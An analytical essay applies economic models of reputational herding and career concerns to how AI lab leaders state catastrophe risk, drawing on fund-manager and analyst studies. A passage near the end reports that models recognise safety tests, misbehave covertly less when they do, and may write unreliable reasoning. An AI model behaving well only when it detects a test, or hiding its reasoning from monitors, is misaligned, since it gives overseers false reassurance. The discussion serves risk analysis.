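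Hirshleifer and Teoh point out that in Zwiebel's model it is always best to succeed, so Keynes's unconventional success carries no stigma, and the danger is falling behind. *A Peer-based Model of Fat-tailed Outcomes* (2013) reports a similar complaint from fund managers, that a manager who breaks even gains little when the herd does badly but gets fired when it does well. Hirshleifer and Teoh think Zwiebel's approach could explain why some fund managers keep their portfolios close to a market index while others deliberately depart from it.

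An option can also be safe for opposite reasons. In Lukyanov and Vlasova's model, the evaluator learns nothing about the expert from a safe recommendation. An expert who would gain 5 points of reputation from a visible success and lose 20 from a visible failure recommends the risky option only if he thinks it at least 80 per cent likely to succeed, because 20/(5 + 20) = 0.8. Otherwise he recommends the safe one. Zwiebel's standard is safe for a middling manager because it reveals more about him than the innovation would. *Reputation, Risk, and Visibility* (2025) concludes that conservatism should be weaker where the safe option is already revealing, which is roughly the reverse of Zwiebel's mechanism. So it matters how much the usual statement about AI risk reveals about a speaker's judgement.

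### What a standard would be in talk about risk

For lab leaders, the industry standard might be an accepted wording, such as saying that AI could cause a catastrophe and deserves serious attention, or a customary range of probabilities, such as 10 to 25 per cent. The innovation would be a statement that better conveys the speaker's own evidence, perhaps a probability for a particular kind of disaster by a particular year.

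This translation is flawed because factory managers with the same machine still earn different profits, which reveal their ability, whereas lab leaders who make the same statement get the same result. If five leaders say 10 per cent and the deadline passes without a catastrophe, all five have done equally well, and subtracting the average doesn't distinguish them. A customary range of estimates helps only slightly, because one event allows only one comparison between a leader who says 10 per cent and another who says 25. The lower estimate does better unless a catastrophe occurs. Even that comparison requires an outcome, which may never come.

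Lab leaders would come closer to Zwiebel's standard by answering the same questions than by giving the same answer. They could all give probabilities for the same list of events in the coming year, such as whether any model will pass a certain test of dangerous capability. Each leader could then be scored individually, and a surprise that fooled everyone would show up as a common error. If the average forecast on some topic was off by 20 percentage points, a leader who was off by 10 would look good. A leader who answered only questions he wrote himself would have no such benchmark, even if the questions were good.

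Zwiebel's model may also fit laboratories' actions better than their leaders' statements. If most companies test their AI models the same way before release, each company will have its own accident record, but a flaw in the shared method will increase accidents at all of them. A company with a different method would find it harder to show that its accidents were bad luck. But an accident record mostly measures how well someone runs a laboratory, not how well they judge catastrophe risk.

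An accepted wording could be popular for the opposite reason, that it is too vague for anyone to learn much from it. It would then resemble Lukyanov and Vlasova's safe recommendation, and its popularity would not be evidence for Zwiebel's explanation. That explanation also requires an abrupt penalty, such as dismissal, and whether lab leaders face anything like that for a statement about risk is a separate question.

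### What evidence would show a more accurate benchmark

The most direct test would use speakers with a track record on questions that have since been settled. Investors or recruits who had not seen that record would read the speakers' statements about risk and rate each speaker's judgement. If a standard wording gives a more accurate benchmark, the ratings should match the record more closely for speakers who used it than for those who used their own words. Agreement among the raters would not show this, because they might give everyone the same mark if they had no basis for telling the speakers apart.

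A second test would look at reputations after an event that proves the accepted wording wrong. Zwiebel's model predicts that the reputations of those who used it will hardly change, no matter who said it first, while someone who was just as wrong in his own words will lose more. Scharfstein and Stein's model also predicts a milder penalty for those who followed, but the first speaker should still lose reputation, because his statement reflected his own evidence.

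Zwiebel's model also predicts that the most and least able speakers will depart from the shared wording, and that more speakers of middling ability will adopt it as it spreads and comparison becomes easier. Testing this requires a measure of ability that does not depend on the statements. Otherwise an observer could call every dissenter either very able or very weak, and the prediction could never be proved wrong.

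Even an accurate benchmark of this kind would miss errors that all lab leaders share. Yildirim argues that relative evaluation can filter out similar talents along with similar luck. It can also filter out similar failings. If all the leaders underrated the danger by the same amount, comparing them with one another would remove the error as though it were a common shock. To find it, someone would have to ask people outside the labs the same questions.

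## Graham's model and the tests on people whose forecasts are scored

In Zwiebel's model, managers conform to a standard they all know from the start. Graham (1999), in *Herding among investment newsletters*, returns to the case where one person speaks first and another can follow, and asks who is most likely to follow. In his model, an analyst is likely to herd if her reputation is high, her ability is low, or strong public information contradicts her private signal. Herding is also common when analysts' informative signals are positively correlated.

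High reputation and low ability have the same effect because ability is how good an analyst's signals are, while reputation is how good the evaluator thinks they are. In Scharfstein and Stein's model, nobody knows more about a manager's type than anybody else, so a manager's own estimate of his ability is the same as his reputation. In practice the two can be very different.

Graham and Harvey (1994), in *Market Timing Ability and Volatility Implied in Investment Newsletters' Asset Allocation Recommendations*, scored 237 newsletters that told readers how to divide their money between shares and cash. They compared each newsletter's returns with those of an equally volatile fixed mix of shares and cash. From 1980 to 1992, 200 of the 237 did worse than the fixed mix. One of the best-known newsletters, the Granville Market Letter, lost 5.4 per cent a year in its traders' portfolio, while the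 S&P 500 share index returned about 16 per cent a year. Graham's model predicts that the writer of such a newsletter would be especially likely to copy others, because he has a reputation to protect and little private information.

### Why these conditions encourage copying

The earlier two-manager example, in which smart people always get the same signal, can illustrate each prediction. Again, the calculations do not come from Graham's paper. Here, an analyst has just heard a leader contradict the analyst's signal.

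Suppose she knows how reliable her signals are, but the evaluator doesn't. With the reputations from that example, she does better by contradicting the leader only if, after hearing him, she is still at least 88 per cent sure she is right. An analyst of low ability will rarely be that sure.

Strong public information can have the same effect as a leader. In the earlier example, a starting opinion of 70 per cent was enough to make managers with bad signals invest without hearing from anyone else.

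Correlation matters because it makes a lone error look worse than a shared one. In the earlier example, the gain from copying almost disappeared when the correlation was weak.

The effect of reputation is less straightforward. The table below varies the follower's reputation and keeps the leader's at 0.50.

| Follower's reputation | Her confidence in her own signal after the leader contradicts it | Reputation lost by a lone error | Gain from copying | Gain from copying if her confidence is fixed at 50% |
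|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 40% | 0.16 | 0.15 | 0.12 |
| 0.50 | 50% | 0.37 | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| 0.80 | 65% | 0.42 | 0.14 | 0.23 |
| 0.95 | 76% | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.11 |

An analyst with a low reputation has little to lose, so being wrong alone lowers it by only 0.16. An analyst whose reputation is 0.80 loses much more. One at 0.95 loses less than that, because the evaluator is so convinced of her ability that he mostly blames bad luck for the error.

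Reputation also affects how much she trusts her own signal. In this example she knows only what the evaluator knows, so a high reputation gives her good reason to believe her signal and makes copying less attractive. In the fourth column, the gain from copying is already falling between 0.50 and 0.80. The last column removes this effect, and the gain then rises, as Graham predicts, until her reputation reaches about 0.70, and falls after that.

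The gains in the last column also depend on the leader's reputation, and roughly double if it is 0.80 instead of 0.50. Disagreeing with a leader whom everyone considers able hurts the follower's reputation more, because the evaluator will tend to blame the follower for the disagreement.

### The test on newsletters that could follow Value Line

Graham tested his model on analysts who publish investment newsletters. The leader was Value Line, a well-known newsletter whose recommendations the others could see and follow. He found that an analyst was likely to herd on Value Line's recommendation if her reputation was high, her ability was low, or signal correlation was high. He does not mention the prediction about public information in his summary of the results.

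The result for ability is the weakest evidence for a reputational motive. An analyst who cares only about being right should also follow a better-informed newsletter if her own information is poor, so an informational cascade would produce the same pattern.

The result for reputation is harder to explain as a cascade, since in a pure cascade it doesn't matter what other people think of the analyst. But reputation may be correlated with something else that encourages agreement. For example, newsletters with many subscribers might have more cautious readers, who want conventional advice. Newsletters don't get their reputations at random, so comparing well-regarded newsletters with obscure ones can't rule this out.

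Two newsletters will often agree because their analysts read the same data, so a correlation between their recommendations may reflect spurious herding. To establish herding in the model's sense, a researcher would have to know that the analyst's own evidence pointed away from Value Line's recommendation, and that evidence is private. The researcher can control for public information that might have influenced both newsletters, but can't observe what the analyst would have written if Value Line had made no recommendation.

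### Yan's opposite prediction

Yan (2025), in *Unpacking the Conditions of Reputational Herding*, agrees with Graham about correlation but not about reputation. In Yan's model, people with a high reputation are *less* likely to herd, because their reputation makes them more confident in their own signals and protects them from reputational penalties if things turn out badly.

Both reasons appear in the table above, where confidence in the signal rises from 50 to 76 per cent as reputation rises from 0.50 to 0.95, and the penalty for a lone error eventually falls. The two models therefore differ partly in what changes when reputation changes. Graham treats ability as a separate condition with the opposite effect, so his prediction about reputation compares analysts with equal ability but different reputations. In Yan's model, a decision maker can learn from her own reputation that her signals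 are good. If reputation brings no extra confidence, the protection against penalties has to produce the whole effect, and in the example it is strong enough only above a reputation of about 0.70.

Yan's test uses sell-side analysts, who work for brokerages and publish forecasts and recommendations about companies' shares. Some of them win performance-based awards. Yan compares the winners with runners-up of similar ability, because winners are probably better than other analysts and comparing them with everyone else would mix the effect of reputation with that of ability. The method, called *difference-in-differences*, compares how much each group changed. Suppose, with invented numbers, that winners followed the herd in 40 per cent of their forecasts before the award and 33 per cent after it, while runners-up went from 40 to 38 per cent. The runners-up's fall of 2 points reflects something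 that made both groups a little bolder, perhaps a calmer market. Subtracting it from the winners' fall of 7 points leaves 5 points as the estimated effect of the award.

Yan's dissertation, *Consequences of Winning*, contains an earlier version of the study and reports that analysts herded less after their reputation rose. This is better evidence about reputation than a simple comparison of famous and obscure analysts. The estimate depends on the assumption that winners and runners-up would have changed by the same amount without the award. If the judges picked analysts who were already becoming bolder, the method would attribute to the award a change that would have happened anyway.

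An award can also change an analyst's career options as well as her reputation. In the same dissertation, Yan followed the careers of about 3,000 analysts and found that award winners were 30 to 40 per cent more likely to become entrepreneurs. An analyst who could leave and start a company has less reason to fear her employer, so she might speak more freely even if no one's opinion of her ability had changed, including her own.

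The prediction about correlation helps to separate reputational herding from learning. When the leader's information overlaps heavily with the analyst's own, she can learn little from him. She should then copy him less if she only wants to be right, but more if she wants to protect her reputation, because she can share the blame. *Unpacking the Conditions of Reputational Herding* reports that the overall results are consistent with the reputational mechanism. In the dissertation, Yan describes the behaviour as herding to "avoid being uniquely wrong" even when the decision makers know it makes them less likely to be right.

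Graham's and Yan's findings may both be correct. Analysts who win awards, or narrowly miss them, are near the top of their profession, where a further gain in reputation might mainly protect them. Newsletter writers may vary more in reputation, and for many of them a better reputation may mainly be something to lose. This would fit the example, though neither study directly tests whether the effect of reputation reverses at some level.

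Other studies of analysts don't settle the question. Clement and Tse (2005), in *Financial Analyst Characteristics and Herding Behavior in Forecasting*, classified earnings forecasts as herding or bold. Analysts were more likely to be bold if their past forecasts had been accurate, they had more experience or they worked for a larger brokerage, and less likely if they followed many industries. Bold forecasts were more accurate than herding ones.

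But Jegadeesh and Kim, in *Do Analysts Herd?*, found that analysts at larger brokerages herd more. They tested for herding by looking at how share prices reacted when analysts revised their recommendations to buy or sell. If investors know that analysts like to stay near the consensus, they should learn more from a revision away from it than from one towards it. Share prices did react more strongly to revisions away from the consensus. If brokerage size is taken as a measure of reputation, earnings forecasts therefore support Yan's answer and recommendations support Graham's. But size may be a poor measure of reputation, since a large firm can give an analyst better data as well as a famous name.

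In more recent work, Wei Chen, Lili Dai and Hun-Tong Tan study how much analysts rely on companies' earnings guidance. More reputable analysts rely on it less, according to UNSW BusinessThink's *How reputation affects the quality of analysts' earnings forecasts*. This finding is closer to Yan's prediction than to Graham's, although following a company's management isn't the same as following other analysts.

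### What happens to people who stand apart

The models assume that being wrong alone damages a career more than being wrong with others. Several studies have examined what happens to people who depart from the majority, starting with mutual fund managers.

In *Career Concerns of Mutual Fund Managers* (1999), Chevalier and Ellison followed 453 managers who had sole charge of a growth or growth-and-income fund at the start of 1992, 1993 or 1994. A manager who was still in charge at the start of the next year counted as having kept the job. They classified departures by comparing how much money the manager ran before and after, and counted a departure as a termination if the manager disappeared from fund management or moved to a smaller fund. Terminations made up 15.5 per cent of the 1,320 yearly observations, and promotions 2.8 per cent.

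Managers who performed poorly were more likely to lose their jobs, particularly if they were younger. For younger managers, the risk fell steeply as performance improved from very bad to average, then levelled off. An outstanding year therefore made their jobs little safer than an average one, but they could lose their jobs after a terrible year, which gave them a reason to avoid bets that might go badly wrong.

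Young managers were also more likely to lose their jobs if their funds' holdings differed a lot from those of similar funds, for instance because they had invested much more in one industry. This held even after Chevalier and Ellison allowed for performance. Younger managers accordingly held more conventional portfolios and took less risk of the kind that doesn't come from the market as a whole.

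This supports the idea that it is risky for managers to deviate from their peers, but the sharing-the-blame claim is more specific. In the example with correlated signals, being alone hurts a manager's reputation much more when he is wrong than when he is right. A fund company that just disliked unusual portfolios might punish deviation equally in good years and bad ones. The most direct test would therefore be whether unusual holdings harmed managers who lost money more than those who made it.

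*Security Analysts' Career Concerns and Herding of Earnings Forecasts* (Hong, Kubik and Solomon, 2000) found a similar pattern among analysts. Inexperienced analysts were more likely than experienced ones to lose their jobs for inaccurate forecasts. At the same level of accuracy, they were also more likely to lose their jobs for bold forecasts, meaning ones far from the consensus. They deviated less from the consensus, were less likely to issue timely forecasts, and revised their forecasts more often. People who want to see what others say first would be expected to wait and then revise, but this behavior could also mean that beginners need more time to understand a company.

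Employers in this industry do not reward accuracy alone. Hong and Kubik (2003), in *Analyzing the Analysts*, found that relatively accurate analysts were more likely to move up to a prestigious brokerage. Among equally accurate analysts, those who were more optimistic than the consensus also did better. When an analyst covered shares that her own firm had underwritten (helped sell to investors), her career depended less on accuracy and more on optimism. So even when every forecast can eventually be checked, employers may want something other than good judgement.

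### Do the less skilled follow the crowd?

*Does Herding Behavior Reveal Skill?* (Jiang and Verardo, 2018) tested the connection between skill and herding on 2,255 actively managed American share funds from 1990 to 2009. The study measured whether a fund's trades each quarter resembled those that all large institutions had made in the previous quarter. It adjusted for each share's recent returns, the company's size and its ratio of book value to market value, because funds with the same investment style would buy similar shares without copying. It then averaged each fund's quarterly results, giving more weight to recent quarters.

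Each quarter they sorted funds into ten groups by this measure. The funds that followed the crowd most closely earned 2.28 percentage points a year less than those most inclined to trade against it. Adjustments for various kinds of risk put the gap between 1.68 and 2.52 points. Two years after the sorting, the gap was still about 0.10 points a month, compared with 0.19 in the first quarter, whereas a gap due to luck should have disappeared quickly.

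To check whether funds that traded against the crowd did well only because crowds push prices too far, Jiang and Verardo looked at shares that institutions were not trading heavily. Among these, the shares on which the contrarian funds had bet most still outperformed those held mostly by herding funds by 0.38 percentage points a month, after adjustment for risk. The contrarian funds' trades also predicted what institutions would buy next, unlike those of the herding funds.

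All of this fits Graham's prediction that people of low ability herd, but it doesn't establish their motive. A less skilled manager might follow the crowd because he honestly believes it knows more than he does.

Data on managers' careers bear more directly on the motive for herding. Jiang and Verardo estimated the probability that a fund's sole manager would lose the position and disappear from the data. For managers with little experience, it was 7.4 per cent among those most inclined to trade against the crowd and 5.1 per cent among those most inclined to follow it. For experienced managers, the figures were 4.4 and 4 per cent, and the effect of herding was not statistically significant. Less experienced managers also herded more, and their herding was more strongly linked to poor later performance.

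On these figures, then, a young manager could make his job safer by following the crowd, even though the funds that did so earned less for their investors. But a manager who leaves to run a hedge fund also disappears from data on mutual funds. If talented contrarians left for better jobs, trading against the crowd would look riskier than it was. Chevalier and Ellison's definition of termination has the same weakness, though they argue that few departures should be promotions because managing a growth fund is already close to the top of the profession.

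### A high reputation is different from a settled one

Experienced people herd less and often have better reputations, but this is weak support for Yan because experience mostly measures how much evidence the evaluator already has. Chevalier and Ellison chose a manager's age as their main variable partly because it is a proxy for how much the market knows about him. The same caution applies to a 2002 study by Owen Lamont, mentioned by Jiang and Verardo, which found that younger economic forecasters herded more than older ones.

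The kind of updating used for Hermalin and Weisbach's model illustrates the difference. If the evaluator's starting opinion has precision τ and a new result has precision η, the estimate of ability changes by η/(τ + η) times the surprise. Suppose η is 1, and τ is 1 for a newcomer and 9 for a veteran. If both have the same reputation and both do 2 units worse than expected, the newcomer's estimated ability falls by 1 and the veteran's by only 0.2. The veteran risks less by being bold because one result hardly changes anyone's opinion of him, even if that opinion is mediocre.

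Chevalier and Ellison's data are also consistent with another explanation, which they call entrenchment. Older managers may be harder to remove, which would give them less to fear from an unusual portfolio, whatever the market had learned about them.

Experience, awards and reputation are therefore not interchangeable. Researchers can isolate the effect of a higher reputation only by comparing people who are equally able and whom evaluators know equally well. Yan's comparison of winners with runners-up comes closest, though the award may also reduce evaluators' uncertainty.

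### What makes the tests possible

Chevalier and Ellison explain that mutual funds are a good place to study career concerns because many managers hold similar jobs and anyone can observe their returns. Researchers can also find out the managers' ages and see when they are replaced. They can see how the managers invest, or infer it from their returns. Newsletters and stock analysts offer similar advantages because their recommendations and forecasts are on record and can soon be checked against market results.

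These people also make many forecasts. Graham and Harvey had 15,133 monthly observations, and Jiang and Verardo had 56,116 quarterly observations of funds. With this many observations, researchers can compare people who face the same market conditions and estimate small effects, such as a difference of two percentage points in the risk of losing a job.

A long record is just as useful for judging an individual. In the example, an analyst's reputation rises from 0.50 to 0.62 after one correct forecast. If the outcomes are independent, it reaches 0.87 after 8 correct forecasts out of 10 and 0.98 after 16 out of 20. An analyst who covers twenty companies could collect that many results in a single quarter, although one economic shock might affect many of the companies at once.

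Graham's model makes opposite predictions about ability and fame, so testing them requires a measure of ability that doesn't depend on fame. Results that arrive soon after a forecast also provide that measure. Graham and Harvey could see that a prominent newsletter had lost money for thirteen years. They could not have told from its prominence alone whether its writer was skilled or just widely read.

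## Checking what is known about a lab leader's ability

Unlike newsletter writers, the heads of AI companies have no long record showing how well they judge the chance of an AI catastrophe. The models still require some ability that evaluators are unsure about, so anyone applying the models has to specify that ability and then ask what evaluators and the leaders themselves believe about it.

### Which ability matters

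Hermalin and Weisbach describe a manager's ability as many-sided. It can mean making good decisions, leading people, or having a style and strategy that suit the company. Economists usually model it as a single number, which in many models is just the expected profit under that manager. This simplification loses little for a board, which mostly cares about profit, but it leaves out a lot that matters to someone who wants to know how dangerous AI is.

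In Scharfstein and Stein's sense, a lab leader is smart if his private evidence, as he reads it, is more likely to be alarming when the danger is real than when it isn't. He is dumb if it is equally likely to be alarming either way, because of the evidence itself or how he reads it. A dumb leader may still build excellent models, raise billions and run his company well.

The ability to build AI systems and the ability to judge the risk of catastrophe probably overlap a little. The chance of a catastrophe depends partly on how capable AI systems become, and people who build them should have a better idea of that than outsiders. But it also depends on whether safeguards hold, who misuses the systems and how governments react, and experience of building models helps less with those questions.

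Suppose half of all technology executives judge catastrophe risk well. If 60 per cent of the good judges and 50 per cent of the others succeed in business, success raises the probability that an executive is a good judge from 50 to about 55 per cent. An evaluator who gave success the same weight as a correct forecast in the baseline example would put this probability at 62 per cent. Because all lab leaders run leading companies, this evidence hardly helps to rank them against each other.

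### What success in business tells an evaluator

Research on expert forecasting gives little reason to infer more than that. For *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), the psychologist Philip Tetlock collected tens of thousands of forecasts from 284 people who commented or advised on politics and economics for a living. They were hardly more accurate in their own field than outside it, and those the media consulted most tended to do worse. In 1933, Alfred Cowles had already documented the poor record of share tips and price predictions from prominent pundits and agencies (cited in Marinovic, Ottaviani and Sorensen, *Forecasters’ Objectives and Strategies*, 2013).

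They also quote *The Economist* on the "surprisingly good performance" of some London dustmen who forecast the economy. They attribute this, perhaps half in jest, to the dustmen having no reputation as forecasters to protect. If that is right, some experts know more than their published forecasts suggest. A lab leader's poor public forecast could likewise reflect poor judgement or caution about what to say in public.

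Evaluators also make mistakes. Hermalin and Weisbach review psychological evidence that people give too much weight to new information and too little to what they knew before. They also discuss people's tendency to see a winning streak in what may be luck, and to credit a person with results that came from circumstances. An investor with these biases who watches an AI company grow tenfold might conclude that its leader has good judgement about everything.

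Evaluators have reason to be uncertain about this ability, as the models assume, since nobody has seen enough evidence to be sure. But reputational herding depends on what evaluators believe, justified or not, and a leader has little to protect in front of an investor who is already certain that he is brilliant. A company's value is a poor measure of its leader's judgement about catastrophe, but investors, recruits and officials may not recognise this.

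### Speakers who know how able they are

Scharfstein and Stein also assume that managers know no more about their own ability than the market does. *Analyst Forecasts and Herding Behavior* (Trueman, 1994) shows that stock analysts tend to publish forecasts closer to existing expectations than their information justifies, and to imitate forecasts that other analysts have already announced. An analyst with poor information loses the least by doing this. Marinovic and colleagues note that a forecast far from the consensus can therefore look like a sign of good information. This gives an analyst who knows her own ability a reason to stand out.

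Ottaviani and Sørensen work out the extreme case, in which every manager knows for certain whether he is smart or dumb and signals are independent. Smart managers then report their signals honestly, however one-sided the starting opinion is. Dumb managers know their signals are worthless, so they try to look like smart ones.

With the baseline example's numbers and a starting belief that the project has a 70 per cent chance of success, managers who don't know their type all invest. If they do know it, smart ones decline whenever their signal is bad, which is 38 per cent of the time. Dumb ones decline about 36 per cent of the time, even though they believe success is more than twice as likely as failure. Dumb managers can't all invest, because declining would then prove that a manager was smart.

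Real people are somewhere in between. In Avery and Chevalier's model, each manager has some private information about his ability without being sure of it. Suppose the second manager knows he is more likely to be smart than the market thinks, and his signal contradicts the first manager's decision. What happens to his reputation if he dissents and the evaluator correctly takes this as a sign of private confidence?

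The second manager prefers to dissent if his private odds of being smart are high enough, and that threshold depends on how often smart managers disagree with the first manager. In the baseline example, smart managers always get the same signal, so a smart second manager disagrees only if the first is dumb and happens to get a different signal, which occurs 25 per cent of the time. A dumb second manager disagrees 50 per cent of the time, so disagreement halves the odds that he is smart. If his private odds were two to one, a probability of 0.67, they fall to even, and his reputation is 0.50. Copying would also have left him at 0.50, so he prefers to dissent when his private probability is above 0.67.

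With independent signals, a smart second manager disagrees with the first one 41 per cent of the time, which is much closer to a dumb manager's 50 per cent. Disagreement is then weaker evidence against him, and the threshold falls to 0.55. Ottaviani and Sørensen's general formulas are

θ / [1 − θ(1 − θ)] for correlated signals, and

θ / [1 − θ(1 − θ)(1 − 4p(1 − p))] for independent ones,

where θ is the reputation both managers start with and p is how often a smart manager's signal is right.

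A manager whose private estimate is 0.60 will therefore copy if signals are correlated, because he can share the blame, and dissent if they aren't. The thresholds also rise with reputation. If both managers start at 0.80, the thresholds become 0.95 with correlated signals and 0.85 without, so a well-regarded manager has to be very sure of his own ability before he gains from dissenting. His estimate of himself matters less than how far it exceeds the evaluator's.

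Dassiou (1999), in *The impact of signal dependence and own ability awareness on herding behaviour*, combines perfect correlation between signals, which encourages herding, with perfect self-knowledge, which discourages it.

### Dissent for show

In the baseline example, a second manager who is certain that he is smart will contradict the first manager only if dissent itself makes him look sure of his ability. Suppose the evaluator doesn't take dissent as a sign of confidence and uses the reputations from the earlier table of 160 pairs. The second manager then expects a reputation of 0.45 from contradicting the first and 0.50 from copying him, so he copies.

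This creates an opportunity for people who only seem sure. Suppose everyone has been copying, and the evaluator assumes that anyone who dissents was 80 per cent sure of being smart. The table shows what three dissenters could expect.

| True chance that the dissenter is smart | Average reputation after dissenting | Reputation after copying |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| 50%, but he feels 80% sure | 0.60 | 0.50 |
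| 20%, and he knows it | 0.56 | 0.50 |

The overconfident man in the second row gains from dissenting although his confidence is unfounded, and the man in the third row gains by bluffing. These gains will shrink, because an evaluator who sees so many people dissenting will give them less credit for it. But Ottaviani and Sørensen find that when private information about ability is good enough to break up the herd, some unpromising managers still bluff, contradicting their predecessor when they shouldn't.

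Levy (2004), in *Anti-herding and strategic consultation*, similarly concludes that decision makers who care about their careers contradict public information too much, including other people's recommendations. Some avoid consulting advisers even though the advice is free. Advisers who expect this may distort their advice, even if they care only about getting the right result. By analogy, a lab leader who wanted to look like an independent thinker might avoid asking his safety researchers, and they might overstate or understate their findings to compensate. Outsiders would then have trouble learning from either the leader or the researchers what was known inside the lab.

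There is some evidence that real forecasters rely too heavily on their own information. Marinovic and colleagues studied forecasts of American economic growth that *Business Week* collected each year from 1972 to 2004. They estimate that forecasters gave their private information a weight of 27 per cent, when 13 per cent would have produced the most accurate forecasts. They attribute this to competition, because forecasters get more attention for being right when few others are. They concede that overconfidence would also fit the data.

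Other findings they cite make it harder to treat dissent as a sign of ability. The older forecasters whom Lamont found to be bolder were also less accurate. Another study found that both the best and the worst past performers were bolder than those in the middle. A third found that low-skilled analysts became much bolder as the environment became more uncertain, which is worrying for a subject as uncertain as catastrophic risk from AI.

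The incentive to stand out also depends on how settled opinion is. Marinovic and colleagues explain that when an outcome is very uncertain at the start, a forecaster gains little by being far from the average expectation, so forecasters stay closer to it. When opinion is firm, an unusual forecast is a stronger signal of good information, so forecasters exaggerate their difference from the average. A lab leader might therefore see more to gain by departing from a widely accepted range of probabilities than from a scatter of guesses.

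The assumption that lab leaders don't know their own ability is only partly true. They can't learn how good they are at forecasting AI catastrophes from past forecasts, because none have been settled. They do know some things that evaluators don't, such as how often their private predictions about their own models came true, but accuracy on such near-term questions may not carry over to catastrophe. They may also believe they know much more about their ability than they do, and this belief can be enough to make them dissent. A confident leader's break with his peers therefore doesn't establish that he has seen something they haven't. Agreement doesn't establish that a leader doubts himself either, because in the example even a man who was certain of his ability preferred to copy when he couldn't show others his confidence.

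### What the laboratories share and what they keep private

The other assumption to test is that able people's signals are correlated. Lab leaders share a lot of evidence. They can all read the same published research and literature on AI risk, including the *International AI Safety Report*, which a large group of academics and other experts first published in January 2025. Outside evaluators such as the non-profit METR and Britain's AI Security Institute have tested models from more than one company. Staff take knowledge with them when they move, and former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic. In August 2025, these two companies published results from running their own safety tests on each other's publicly available models.

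Other evidence stays inside the company, including how its unreleased models behave, which tests it ran but didn't publish, and what went wrong when its staff used a model before release. SB 53, a 2025 California law, requires large developers to send state officials summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. Those officials may therefore see some evidence that rival laboratories don't.

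None of this yet shows that leaders' signals are correlated in the sense the model needs. If five leaders read the same accurate test result and all become more worried, they agree because the result reflects the true state of the world. They could share the blame only if evidence misled several able people at once.

Shared evidence does matter for an outsider combining the leaders' opinions, even if the evidence is accurate and everyone is honest. Marinovic and colleagues show that an average of honest forecasts gives too much weight to what all the forecasters knew beforehand. Suppose five leaders estimate how many years it will be until AI systems acquire some dangerous ability. The published evidence suggests ten years. Each leader also has private evidence of the same quality, which suggests four years on average. Each leader weights the two equally, so their average estimate is seven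 years. But that counts the published evidence five times. Counting it once, alongside the five pieces of private evidence, gives five years.

It is also hard to tell shared evidence from influence. Cohn and Juergens (2014) tried to separate the two in analysts' earnings forecasts. They estimate that when one analyst's new forecast is a cent higher than another's latest one, it causes the other to raise hers by 0.21 to 0.36 cents on average. More reputable analysts had more influence. But they found no support for career concerns causing either herding or anti-herding, so an analyst who is influenced by another may simply have learned something from her. A lab leader who raises his risk estimate after hearing a respected rival might be doing the same.

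Disagreement is ambiguous too. Marinovic and colleagues point out that forecasters with the same public information can disagree because they started with different opinions or interpret it differently. Two lab leaders who give very different probabilities may therefore have no important private evidence.

### Which errors would able leaders share?

The best candidate for a blind spot that would mislead all competent lab leaders is a weakness in the tests they rely on. Anthropic reported in its 2025 system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which describes the model's safety tests, that the model sometimes recognised that it was in an artificial test. In the same year, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deception, found that OpenAI's models were less likely to misbehave covertly when they recognised a test. The 2026 edition of the *International AI Safety Report*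 warns that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use. If models behave well only because they recognise the tests, every laboratory that uses such tests could get reassuring results at the same time.

Another candidate is reading the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers. In the July 2025 paper *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and other organisations recommended this as a way to catch bad intentions, but warned that the written reasoning might become unreliable. If that happened unnoticed, every laboratory that had followed the recommendation would be misled.

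Errors like these could fit Scharfstein and Stein's model, because they would affect leaders who take the best available tests seriously. If a leader trusted his instincts instead of test results, his mistakes would be more random. This is a conjecture, since nobody has shown that better judges of risk rely more on these tests.

Other shared errors would not help anyone share the blame. If many people in the industry accept a mistaken argument because everyone around them does, weak leaders may be at least as likely to accept it as able ones. Staff who move between laboratories can spread both good tests and bad arguments, so a judge who counts the moves won't learn which kind of correlation they produce.

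A shock that comes after everyone has spoken can also make their errors coincide. Marinovic and colleagues analyse forecasts of an outcome that such a shock changes. It pushes all the errors in the same direction, even if the forecasters had independent evidence and never influenced each other. For lab leaders, the shock might be a war or an unexpected discovery in how to train models.

A late shock of this kind makes able forecasters' errors more closely correlated than weak forecasters' errors. Suppose the shock has a variance of 1, an able forecaster's own error has a variance of 0.25 and a weak one's has a variance of 4. The correlation between two forecasters' total errors is then 1/1.25, or 0.8, if both are able, but only 1/5, or 0.2, if both are weak. Able forecasters miss by similar amounts because the shock accounts for most of their error. Scharfstein and Stein's model depends on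 this pattern, and forecasts about AI over many years leave plenty of time for shocks. But the calculation assumes that able leaders would be nearly right without the shock, and there is no evidence that this is true of their forecasts about catastrophe.

The assumption of correlated signals also holds partly. The laboratories have enough tests and methods in common for able leaders to be wrong together, but no one has established that able leaders share more errors than weak ones do, and the evidence the laboratories share does not establish it by itself. This gap is serious for leaders whose confidence in themselves is only moderately above their reputation (0.55 to 0.67 in the example), because whether they would copy or dissent depends on how strongly the errors of able people are correlated.

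## Checking who penalises a mistaken or isolated statement

In the models, a single evaluator cares only about the speaker's ability, and the speaker cares only about that evaluator's opinion.

Even then, the speaker can't convey much. Ottaviani and Sørensen (2002), in *Professional Advice*, study an expert whose evidence may be weak or strong and who can choose any message. The evaluator later compares her message with the truth. If he took her at her word, she would usually gain by slightly misstating her evidence. He allows for this, and in equilibrium she has at most two messages that he can believe. She can tell him which way her evidence points, but not how strongly. If lab leaders were in her position, a listener might have to take both "10 per cent" and "25 per cent" to mean only that the speaker is worried.

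A lab leader's position is messier. Directors, investors, employees and officials all judge him, and only some of them can take away his job.

### Who can dismiss a lab leader

| Leader | Who could remove him | What protects him |
|---|---|---|
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | The company's board, which a nonprofit foundation appoints | He sits on both boards, and their members are nearly the same |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | The company's board, most of which an independent trust elects | He and his six co-founders control 50.1% of general shareholder votes |
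| Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | His superiors at Alphabet, Google's parent company | Mainly his value to Alphabet |
| Mark Zuckerberg, Meta | In practice, nobody without his consent | He holds a majority of the votes |
| Elon Musk, xAI | In practice, nobody without his consent | He controls SpaceX, which took over xAI in February 2026 |

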